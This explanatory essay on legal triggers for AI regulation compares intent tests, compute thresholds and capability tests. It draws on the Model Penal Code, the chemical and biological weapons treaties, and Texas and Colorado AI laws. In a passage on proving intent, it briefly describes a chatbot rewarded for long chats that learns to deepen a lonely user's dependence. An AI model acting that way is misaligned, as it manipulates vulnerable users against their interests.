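# Developer intent, compute and capability as legal triggers in AI rules

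## How a law decides which AI development it covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) cover only some developers, models and activities. A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a person, model or activity under it. Legislators have used two broad kinds of trigger in AI laws. An intent test depends on what the developer aims at or knows. An observable trigger depends on something an outsider can check without knowing the developer's intent, such as the computing power used to build a model, the model's test results or release terms, or the developer's revenue.

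Here is one sentence of an invented statute, written both ways:

> A developer who trains an AI model *in order to break into computer networks* must first file a safety plan with the regulator.

> A developer who trains an AI model *with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations* must first file a safety plan with the regulator.

If developer intent triggers the law, a security company that trains a small model to probe its clients' defences has to file. A company that trains an enormous model and sells it as an office assistant does not, even if that model turns out to be better at breaking into systems. If training compute triggers the law, only the second company has to file. A regulator applying the intent trigger has to find out why the developer built the model, while one applying the compute trigger needs a figure that the developer knows roughly before training starts. But the compute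 trigger is not based on a model's ability to break into systems, so its drafters have to hope that it covers the models that worried them.

### What the developer had in mind

"Intent" is used loosely for several different mental states. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four. Its drafters wrote mainly for legislatures, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, and wanted them to stop using words like "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning.

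Suppose criminals use a company's new coding model to break into banks. Under the Model Penal Code, the company acted purposely if break-ins were its "conscious object". It acted knowingly if it only wanted to sell a coding assistant but was aware that break-ins were practically certain to follow. It acted recklessly if it consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of break-ins, say by shelving a tester's warning, and if this was a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would have done. It acted negligently if nobody there thought of the risk but somebody should have. Under strict liability, which the code calls absolute liability, the company's state of mind does not matter. The code allows this for minor violations, and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

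Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness is enough when a criminal statute names no mental state. The code also treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. A developer who has seen strong warning signs therefore gains little by skipping the test that would confirm them.

Purpose is the hardest of these mental states to prove, as the U.S. Supreme Court's majority observed in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), and prosecutors usually have no direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking. Colorado had prosecuted a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. The state had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, which is in effect a negligence standard. The Court required at least recklessness, because people who fear a mistaken conviction will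 also hold back lawful speech. It accepted that some people who make real threats would go free as a result. Free speech has a constitutional protection that model training may not have, but a legislature that writes an intent test into an AI law makes a similar tradeoff. The test protects honest developers whose work is close to the legal line, but it also lets some dishonest developers escape liability because they kept nothing in writing.

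What a person privately wanted may also differ from what the evidence shows the product was for, and a law can use either as its test. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994) concerned the owner of an Iowa shop that sold pipes, scales and "Coke Kits". Federal law prohibited the sale of items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. The Court held that "primarily intended" referred to an item's likely use, not to the seller's state of mind, as the owner had argued. A court can judge likely use from the instructions, the shop display and how people generally use such items. The government still had to prove she knew that customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that she wanted them to. The majority reasoned that a seller's purpose is to sell, so under a purpose test sellers could escape liability by showing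 that drug use was not their "conscious object". Much the same reasoning applies to a company that sells access to an AI model.

Drafters have to be careful with the word "designed", because it can refer to a person's purpose or to an object's features. The Model Penal Code treats it as a synonym for "purposely". In the drug case, the U.S. Supreme Court looked instead to the features of the object, whatever the seller thought. That objective reading works well for a cocaine kit, which has hardly any other use, but the justices conceded that scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise more serious problems of vagueness. A general-purpose model is more like a razor blade, because it can do many different tasks and has no single intended use. A court may therefore have little evidence of what the model was designed for beyond the developer's instructions, marketing and documents. These are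 also the usual evidence of a system's "intended purpose", a term that recurs in AI legislation.

### How much computing power went in

A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable numerical values called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

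For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, attributes about two of these to running the token forward through the model and about four to working backward to find how the parameters should be adjusted. A model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) and 50 trillion training tokens (5 × 10¹³) therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count. The study compared this formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and the results differed by about 6%.

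The other way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak of close to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Erben and colleagues put the usual share between 20% and 60%. At 40%, training the trillion-parameter model would take 100,000 of these chips about 87 days. A training run of that size is hard to hide from the company that supplies the chips or the electricity.

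The figure is still an estimate. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method and expects the result to be accurate to within 30%, which can be difficult to achieve. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of language models, estimates the compute for its larger model at 4.6 × 10²³ operations, using utilisation rates measured on a smaller one. Assuming a flat 30% utilisation would have given less than half that total. Both figures are far below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but for a model close to a threshold, the choice of method could determine whether the law applies.

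A compute threshold also requires a rule about which operations count. Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. Erben and colleagues would in principle exclude the compute used to generate it, because it does not directly change the new model's parameters. The European Commission includes that compute when the data are not public, even for samples the developer discarded. But it excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its official compute total suggests.

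Specialists disagree about how easily compute can be verified. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, describes compute as a quantity that regulators can readily measure and verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm the compute that developers report, or to find training runs that they never disclosed. Both can be true, because records exist that would let an inspector with access check the total, but for now regulators depend heavily on the developer's own figure.

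### What the model can do

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators may imitate real conditions more closely, for instance by giving the model access to a simulated company network and recording how far it gets. A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a rule applies. A statute can set that level as a test score or describe it in words.

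A developer cannot test a model's capabilities before training, because training sets the values of its parameters. The developer can test an unfinished version during training, but further training may change the score. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that capability definitions fit rules about release much better than rules about development. A legislature that wants to stop a dangerous model from being built has to act on a forecast, and training compute is one of the few quantities it can base that forecast on.

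### What a good definition needs

Schuett (2023), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, draws on European and American law to derive six requirements for defining what a rule covers. The definition must not be overinclusive, covering cases the rule was not meant to reach, or underinclusive, missing cases it was meant to reach. It must be precise enough to show clearly whether a case falls inside it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. Schuett traces these four requirements to higher-ranking law: the principle of proportionality, the need for regulation to be effective, and the principle of legal certainty, whose American counterpart is the doctrine against vague statutes. The other two, practicability and flexibility, are matters of good legislative practice. People should be able to apply the definition with little effort, using information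 they typically have, and it should remain usable as technology advances.

Neither version of the invented statute meets all six criteria. The intent test targets the conduct that worries the drafters, and it will not go out of date when the technology changes. It does badly on practicability because the information needed to apply it is in the developer's mind and files. The compute threshold is precise and fairly practicable, but it covers the harmless office assistant, misses the small model that a burglar trains, and has to be revised as the technology changes.

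"Frontier model" is the usual term for the most advanced AI models of the day. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* identifies five elements that a definition of the term can contain, each with its own strength and weakness.

| Element | What it covers | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs | Training compute, number of parameters, size or type of training data | Objective, and open to estimate before training | Only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk; better algorithms make the number obsolete |
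| Capabilities | Competence in one field or across many | Stays meaningful as algorithms improve | Hard to measure, and rarely measurable before training ends |
| Risk | Danger to users or to the public | Can leave out capable models that are demonstrably safe | Even harder to measure than capability |
| Epistemic elements | Whether regulators already understand models of this kind | Reaches unknown dangers, and releases models once they are familiar | Needs a proxy, or an official who classifies each model |
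| Deployment context | Who uses the model, and how many people do | Indicates the kind and scale of possible harm | Seldom informative enough to stand alone |

The epistemic element is the least familiar of these, though American chemicals law has long contained one. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States, and it treats any substance not on the list as "new" and controls it more strictly. Laws have used technical inputs for longer, with worse results. In the 1990s the US government defined supercomputers, for export control, by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, officials raised it repeatedly, and the measure eventually stopped being useful. A compute threshold for AI can cover more and more models as developers spend more on training, and at the same time miss dangerous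 models that better algorithms let developers train with less compute.

The two papers seem to disagree about capabilities. Schuett rates them as precise, while the Institute for Law & AI's paper calls them far harder to measure than compute. But the two papers are discussing different kinds of ability. Schuett's example is whether a system can physically handle objects, which has a yes-or-no answer. Legislators who write about the most advanced models usually care about how good a model is at something, and the Institute's scepticism is better founded for that kind of measurement. Schuett advises combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that are based on one particular machine-learning method. Neither paper treats the developer's private aim as a separate element. The closest is Schuett's category of "applications", which covers what a system is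 used for.

Legislators must also choose how precisely to word the trigger. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which calls standards "principles", finds that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce than standards, but adapt less well, date quickly and encourage box-ticking. For the safety duties of frontier developers, it recommends starting mostly with standards and moving towards rules as knowledge grows. The case for a rule is probably stronger for the trigger, because a developer who cannot tell whether a law applies will either do too much or do nothing. Observable triggers can be rules, such as "more than 10²⁶ operations", or standards, such as "highly capable", which outsiders can test for.

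### The Firm, the Team and the Lab

Three invented developers will serve as test cases for real laws and proposals.

The Firm has annual revenue of $2 billion. It is training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the same amount as in the worked example above, and says that its aim is medical discovery. That may well be true, but a general-purpose model of this size will be able to do many things besides medicine, and the Firm's stated aim doesn't show what they are.

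The Team is four people with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. They are fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on material they chose, to make sexual images of real people who have not consented. This takes 10²¹ operations, or less than four days on eight H100 chips at the same 40% utilisation. The Firm uses 300,000 times as many operations. No plausible compute threshold would cover the Team, yet its purpose is plain from its training material.

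The Lab is a university group that wants to design vaccines. It trains a model mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of viruses, using 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take about two months on 1,000 of the same chips. The Lab's aim is good, but a model that has learned how a virus escapes the immune system could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

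## The chemical and biological weapons treaties, which turn on purpose

Two arms-control treaties have relied on an intent test for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Both cover materials that hospitals, factories and laboratories also need, so whether a holding is lawful depends on its purpose. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, and the two have very different records.

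### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits far more than poison in a bomb or a shell, the usual idea of a chemical weapon. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention, says that idea covers only a small portion of what is banned. Article II treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This two-part test is known as the general purpose criterion.

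The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on living processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. It lists permitted purposes rather than defining a weapons purpose: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical held for any other purpose is a weapon, even if it is in a storage drum and not in a shell.

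The first part of the test concerns the holder's aim, but an inspector can check the second. A laboratory that says it keeps a nerve agent to develop antidotes may well be telling the truth if it has a few grams, but that explanation fails if it has several tonnes.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, as quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, prohibits states from making or keeping biological agents and toxins whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The clause does not contain the word "intended", so on a literal reading a state breaks the rule if it cannot justify what it holds, even if nobody can prove that it planned an attack.

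### Why the drafters did not rely on a list

Armies used chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as weapons in the First World War, and manufacturers now use all three to make ordinary commercial products. A closed list of forbidden chemicals would have been easier to apply, but including these three would have crippled much of the chemical industry, and omitting them would have let armies fill shells with them.

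New chemicals are the other difficulty, because the convention's drafters wanted to cover future poisons as well as existing ones (*What is a chemical weapon?*, on the disarmament blog The Trench). *Towards the Sixth BWC Review Conference and Beyond* (Meselson and Robinson, 2003) points out that the human brain has several thousand kinds of receptor, most of them barely studied, and that chemists will keep finding substances that act on them. Under a purpose test, the treaty covers a new toxic chemical as soon as somebody makes it.

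The history of the Novichok nerve agents supports the argument. The convention's purpose test has covered the whole family since 1997. The convention also has lists, which serve another function. The consolidated text in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* includes entries for these agents, but they took effect only in June 2020, two years after attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England.

It is also hard to decide exactly what a list should cover. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* explains that Britain requires licences for certain close variants of the most dangerous listed chemicals, even those with different registry numbers. Britain then had to write exemptions for products such as shellfish-poisoning test kits and some cancer treatments, which contain tiny amounts of the same substances.

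### How the convention makes purpose checkable

Inspectors cannot visit every place that holds a toxic chemical. Under Article VI, each state must ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes, and must open certain chemicals and facilities to verification. Three schedules list most of the chemicals subject to verification, but the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* specifies that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The convention therefore uses purpose to determine what is illegal, and observable triggers, such as a chemical's identity and weight, to determine who must report and admit inspectors.

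Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as nerve agents and mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Industry may make Schedule 3 chemicals in very large quantities. The more ordinary the chemical, the higher the threshold:

| Chemical | Example | Annual amount above which a plant's activity must be declared | Annual amount above which routine inspections apply |
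|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, specially marked | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

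For Schedule 2 the amounts refer to production, processing or consumption, and in the last two rows to production alone.

Schedule 1 chemicals have stricter rules. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. In Britain, anyone who wants to keep even a small amount needs a licence. The applicant has to state the chemical, the quantity, the place and the reason, and officials check that the type and quantity fit the reason. Government scientists visit the site before the applicant gets a licence. The licence records the purpose and the maximum amount, so an inspector can later check the stock against that maximum.

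Thiodiglycol has uses in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, meaning that a chemist can make the gas from it. Singapore Customs (2025) lists printing ink and ballpoint pen fluids among the civilian products that contain scheduled chemicals.

Suppose an ink factory uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year in one plant. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets the declaration threshold at one tonne, so the plant is above it. By early November, its government must tell the OPCW how much the plant expects to use in the coming year, and by the end of March, how much it used in the past year. Each declaration also covers the purpose of the use, including the type of product.

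The plant is also above the ten-tonne threshold, so inspectors will come. They give at least 48 hours' notice, normally stay no more than 96 hours, and may make at most two routine visits a year. They look for any Schedule 1 chemical, which here would include mustard gas. They also compare the plant's activity with its declarations and check that nobody has diverted the thiodiglycol. If delivery records show 12 tonnes coming in, but ink, waste and remaining stock account for only nine, the company has to explain the other three, and the inspectors can ask it to do so without any evidence of what the managers intended.

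If the plant used six tonnes a year, its government would still have to declare it, but the OPCW would not inspect it routinely. A plant cannot escape a threshold by dropping below it for a single year, because the rules cover each of the previous three years and the next one. Still, a government that wanted to cheat could spread its thiodiglycol over several small plants or hide a plant.

The convention addresses hidden plants through challenge inspections. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, declared or not, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. But no state had requested one by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have preferred less formal missions, in Syria and elsewhere. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against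 Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. The power to request inspections may deter some cheating, but after nearly three decades without a request, it is hard to know how much. In 2025, 51 member states had also yet to designate the airports or other entry points that inspection teams would use.

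### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has a purpose test but no inspectors, declaration thresholds or other verification system. A state that suspects another can consult that state or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Weight thresholds would also be less useful here than for chemicals, because microbes multiply, and a vial that looks like a research sample can quickly become a large stock.

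The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. While the convention was coming into force, Soviet leaders were expanding a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident but had no right to send inspectors.

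Outsiders learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The quantity clause in Article I would have been enough to find the Soviet plants in violation, because they could produce far more anthrax than any vaccine work would justify. But no outside body had the right to inspect the plants, and the Soviet cover story, medicine, was a permitted purpose. Inspections might not have settled everything, since vaccine and weapons production use much of the same equipment. Still, access seems to have helped. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and left suspecting that the work was not defensive, as their hosts insisted it was.

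### Incapacitating gas and law enforcement

In October 2002, armed militants took several hundred people hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka Theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege with a gas based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid that can stop a person breathing. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* puts the deaths from the gas at 125. A US State Department statement, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, puts the number of dead hostages at 129.

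Fentanyl is plainly toxic under the convention, so whether the gas was a chemical weapon depends on whether its purpose was permitted. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the convention does not define "law enforcement". It does define riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure. Because the convention permits law enforcement "including" domestic riot control, a government can argue that the police may use stronger chemicals too. Critics reply that this reading would let governments develop and store battlefield weapons by claiming they are for police use.

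Meselson and Robinson made this objection in 2003. If inspectors found a large stock of toxic munitions and were told it was for law enforcement, they wrote, "that, pretty much, would be the end of it". They also worried about escalation. In 1965 the US Secretary of State said he did not expect gas to be used in ordinary military operations in Vietnam, but American forces later used more than 15 million pounds of the tear gas CS there.

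The United States was one of the governments Chayes, Meselson and Smith were criticising. At the time, influential US military lawyers held that riot control agents were not toxic chemicals under the convention at all, and US weapons reviews had extended the same exemption to some fentanyl-type "calmatives". Their *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* rejected the lawyers' claim because anything that meets the convention's definition of a riot control agent also meets its definition of a toxic chemical, so the purpose test applies to it. That seems right, because temporary incapacitation is enough to make a chemical toxic under Article II.

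By 2021 the United States was co-sponsoring a decision to close the gap. That December the member states adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which using these chemicals as an aerosol does not count as law enforcement. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia were among those against.

Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, raised two objections, according to the Russian news agency TASS. He said that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 substances might qualify, many of them with uses in farming and medicine. The first is an objection to the general purpose criterion itself, which is designed to work without a list. As for the second, the decision covers only aerosolised use by law enforcement, so it does not affect an anaesthetist or a pesticide maker.

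The Russian Federation (2022) also argued, more convincingly, that the decision changed the treaty without following the amendment procedure in Article XV. A single negative vote can block an amendment, whereas other matters of substance need only two thirds of the member states present and voting, a threshold the 85 to 10 vote easily met. The decision narrowed a broad term in the treaty over the objections of states that had accepted the broad term, although supporters described it as a shared understanding of the existing text.

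The states excluded one observable method from law enforcement, the release of a particular class of chemical into the air, instead of trying to define law enforcement more precisely. As a result, nobody has to decide whether a government that uses this method sincerely regards the operation as policing.

### Where the purpose test worked and where it failed

The chemical convention's purpose test works best for a substance like thiodiglycol. The holder has to state a use, that use requires a roughly predictable amount, and an outsider can compare the amount with the records. Chlorine is much harder to control this way. It is on no schedule because so much of industry depends on it, as OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes, and no amount of it triggers a declaration or a routine inspection.

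The definition still covered chlorine once somebody used it as a weapon. In April 2021, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib three years earlier. Later that month the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The vote was 87 to 15, and the suspension was the first in the OPCW's history, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. A treaty that prohibited only the scheduled chemicals would not have covered the attack. But the purpose could be proved only after the attack had happened.

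A broad purpose test can also reach conduct that nobody had in mind. Member states must make the treaty's prohibitions part of their own criminal law, and US prosecutors used the American version against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door knob, car and mailbox. The rival suffered only a minor thumb burn, but the woman had intended harm, which was not on the list of permitted purposes. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct because Congress had not clearly indicated that it should apply to an ordinary local assault.

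## Texas's AI law, which prohibits building systems with harmful intent

Most prohibitions in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, depend on what the developer or user of an AI system was trying to achieve. The Act has no compute threshold, capability threshold or revenue limit, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its purpose test with quantities that an inspector can weigh. The Act covers anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A few of its duties apply regardless of intent, such as a healthcare provider's duty to tell patients when it uses AI in their treatment.

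### "Intent" and "sole intent"

The table compares the first draft, *H.B. No. 1709*, which state representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024, with the codified Act, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025).

| Harm | December 2024 draft | Act in force |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Manipulative techniques with "the objective or the effect" of distorting behaviour, where significant harm is likely | Developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims to" encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime |
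| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care against foreseeable discrimination by high-risk systems | "With the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| Sexual images of children, and sexual deepfakes | Any system "capable of producing" them | "Sole intent" of producing or distributing them, or helping to produce them |
| Sexual chat in the persona of a child | No specific rule | "Intentionally" developing or distributing a system that does this |
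| Infringing constitutional rights | No specific rule | "Sole intent" |
| Social scoring | "With the intent to" score people | Similar intent wording, but for government bodies only |
| Identifying people from biometric data | "For the purpose of" identification | Same purpose wording, but for government bodies only |

The Act does not define intent. In Texas criminal law, a person acts intentionally if the result is their conscious objective or desire, a definition close to that of "purposely" in the Model Penal Code. A court may well borrow that meaning, although the Act is a civil law.

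"Intentionally aims to" and "with the intent to" seem to require much the same proof, namely that the harmful result was one of the developer's aims, though not necessarily the only one. A company that builds a hiring tool both to save its clients time and to keep older applicants off their shortlists has broken the law, even though saving time is a lawful aim.

The clause, however, applies only when making illegal images is the developer's "sole" intent. If another company builds an app intended both to let shoppers see themselves in new clothes and to let users undress strangers in photographs, the clause, on its plain words, does not cover it. Users who make the images may still be committing a crime, but the Act is more lenient toward the app's developer than toward the maker of the biased hiring tool.

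A company that built only an undressing app could argue that its real intent was to make money. The U.S. Supreme Court worried about a similar excuse in the drug-paraphernalia case. A court would probably treat profit as the motive and image-making as the intent, because if profit counted as a second intent, the clause would never apply to a commercial developer. A second function, such as the clothing preview, is a much better defence, because prosecutors would have to persuade the court that it was a sham.

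The clause on sexual chat has a trigger that is easier to observe. The version that the House of Representatives passed, Capriglione, Button and colleagues' *H.B. No. 149*, covered any system "capable of engaging" in such chat, which might have included most general chatbots. The Senate committee's substitute for Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) changed this to a system that "engages" in it, which a tester can check. It is less clear whether the developer must have intended the chats or only the chatbot's release.

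### Why the high-risk draft failed

The December 2024 draft would have regulated AI systems by their use. A system was "high-risk" if it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers would have had to give customers a written report on the system's limitations, training data and foreseeable risks of discrimination. Companies using the system would have had to assess its impact every year.

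Critics objected to the bill at once. Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) warned that it would impose the strictest state restrictions on AI in the country and raise costs for Texas businesses. President Trump also issued an executive order in January 2025 against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for AI companies. The legislature shifted its focus to intentional acts after that order, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, attributes the shift to both the administration's position and industry pressure.

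Capriglione filed the narrower bill in March 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously, and the House accepted the Senate's amendments by 121 votes to 17. The intent test may also protect the Act from federal challenge. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, including those that require bias testing. Driscoll notes that the Texas Act does not require such testing.

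### Discrimination by intent in Texas and by effect in Colorado

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of every 100 men who apply and 30 of every 100 equally qualified women. Lawyers call this a disparate impact, even if nobody at the developer wanted it. Under the Texas Act, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove an intent to discriminate. The attorney general could still use the figures as evidence alongside, for example, a message in which a manager tells engineers to leave the gap alone because clients like it. The case would be much weaker if the developer merely knew about the gap and did nothing.

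But the enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, requires courts to construe the law broadly to promote its purposes. One of these is to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", and a developer can foresee a disparate impact without intending it. Driscoll thinks the two provisions support opposite readings and expects that courts will have to reconcile them.

A court will probably follow the rule on disparate impact, because it is specific and belongs to the new intent test, and apply the instruction to read the law broadly only to vaguer terms, such as "deploy". The drafting history suggests this approach. Capriglione's first draft included almost the same instruction, which fit the draft's duties to guard against foreseeable discrimination. Legislators removed those duties but kept the instruction. They also kept a presumption that defendants used "reasonable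 care as required under this chapter", although nothing else in the chapter now requires reasonable care.

Insurance and banking, which often use automated scoring, are largely outside the discrimination clause. The clause does not apply to insurers that are subject to existing insurance law on unfair practices, and a federally insured bank satisfies it by complying with banking law.

Colorado's 2024 law required developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law's definition of discrimination included unlawful differences in impact, so the developer of the hiring tool could have been liable for failing to take reasonable care, regardless of its intent.

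Colorado never put its original AI Act into practice. Elon Musk's xAI sued over it in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the state repealed and replaced it on May 14 (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the replacement narrower but still significant for the automated decision systems it covers. PYMNTS says it focuses on the real-world outcomes of AI systems rather than the technology itself. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, so Colorado has no enforcement record yet to compare with Texas's.

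Colorado's enforcement plans also refer to intent. The state's Department of Law said in October 2026 that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complained that this phrase was undefined and gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against".

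### Proving what a company intended

The Texas Act does not specify whose intentions count as a company's. Under the Model Penal Code's main rule for corporate crime, the board or a senior manager must have authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence. Federal criminal courts generally hold a company responsible for crimes that any employee commits within their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A Texas court could adopt either approach in a civil case under the Act.

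An engineer might secretly train a tenant-screening model to reject Muslim applicants, believing that landlords will pay more for it, while the managers only want to predict who will pay the rent. The company would have intended to discriminate under the federal approach, but probably not under the Model Penal Code's rule. Under a "sole intent" clause, the federal approach would instead help the company, because a court that counts more employees' aims is more likely to find a lawful one.

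Training data are one source of evidence of those aims, and they are most useful when they are narrow. A dataset that pairs ordinary photographs with nude versions of the same people has few innocent explanations. A general collection of web pages proves very little because it contains so many kinds of material.

Reward design can be equally informative. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to earn higher scores. If the scoring rule deducts points whenever the model recommends a woman, the developer has written its aim into the code. A rule that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking is more ambiguous. The chatbot may learn to deepen a lonely user's dependence on it, but the rule proves only that the developer wanted long conversations.

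Internal messages often prove what a company knew more easily than what it intended. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. If true, that would be good evidence of recklessness, but it would not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to be harmed.

Marketing can show what a product is for, as the shop display did in the drug-paraphernalia case. An advertisement that promises to "undress anyone" would be hard to explain away. But companies can shape this evidence, and lawyers are advising them to do so. Norton Rose Fulbright recommends written policies that clearly express a company's "intent, purpose and aim", and Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, suggest recording a system's intended purposes to protect against accusations. A judge should trust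 a candid message between engineers more than a policy that lawyers wrote for an investigator to read. If investigators find no such messages, though, the policy may be the best evidence in the case.

### Investigations, defences and penalties

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, except that agencies can sanction their own licence holders after a court has found a violation. An investigation requires only one complaint, submitted through the attorney general's website, and Ferraro and Saber point out that it need not be sworn or verified. The attorney general can then demand a "high-level description" of the system's purpose, intended use and outputs, along with the type of training data, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. The attorney general can also demand other reasonably necessary documents, which might include reward specifications and internal messages.

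The legislature gave the attorney general until September 1, 2026 to open the complaint page, so this power may have been unavailable for much of the Act's first year. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, describes the page as live.

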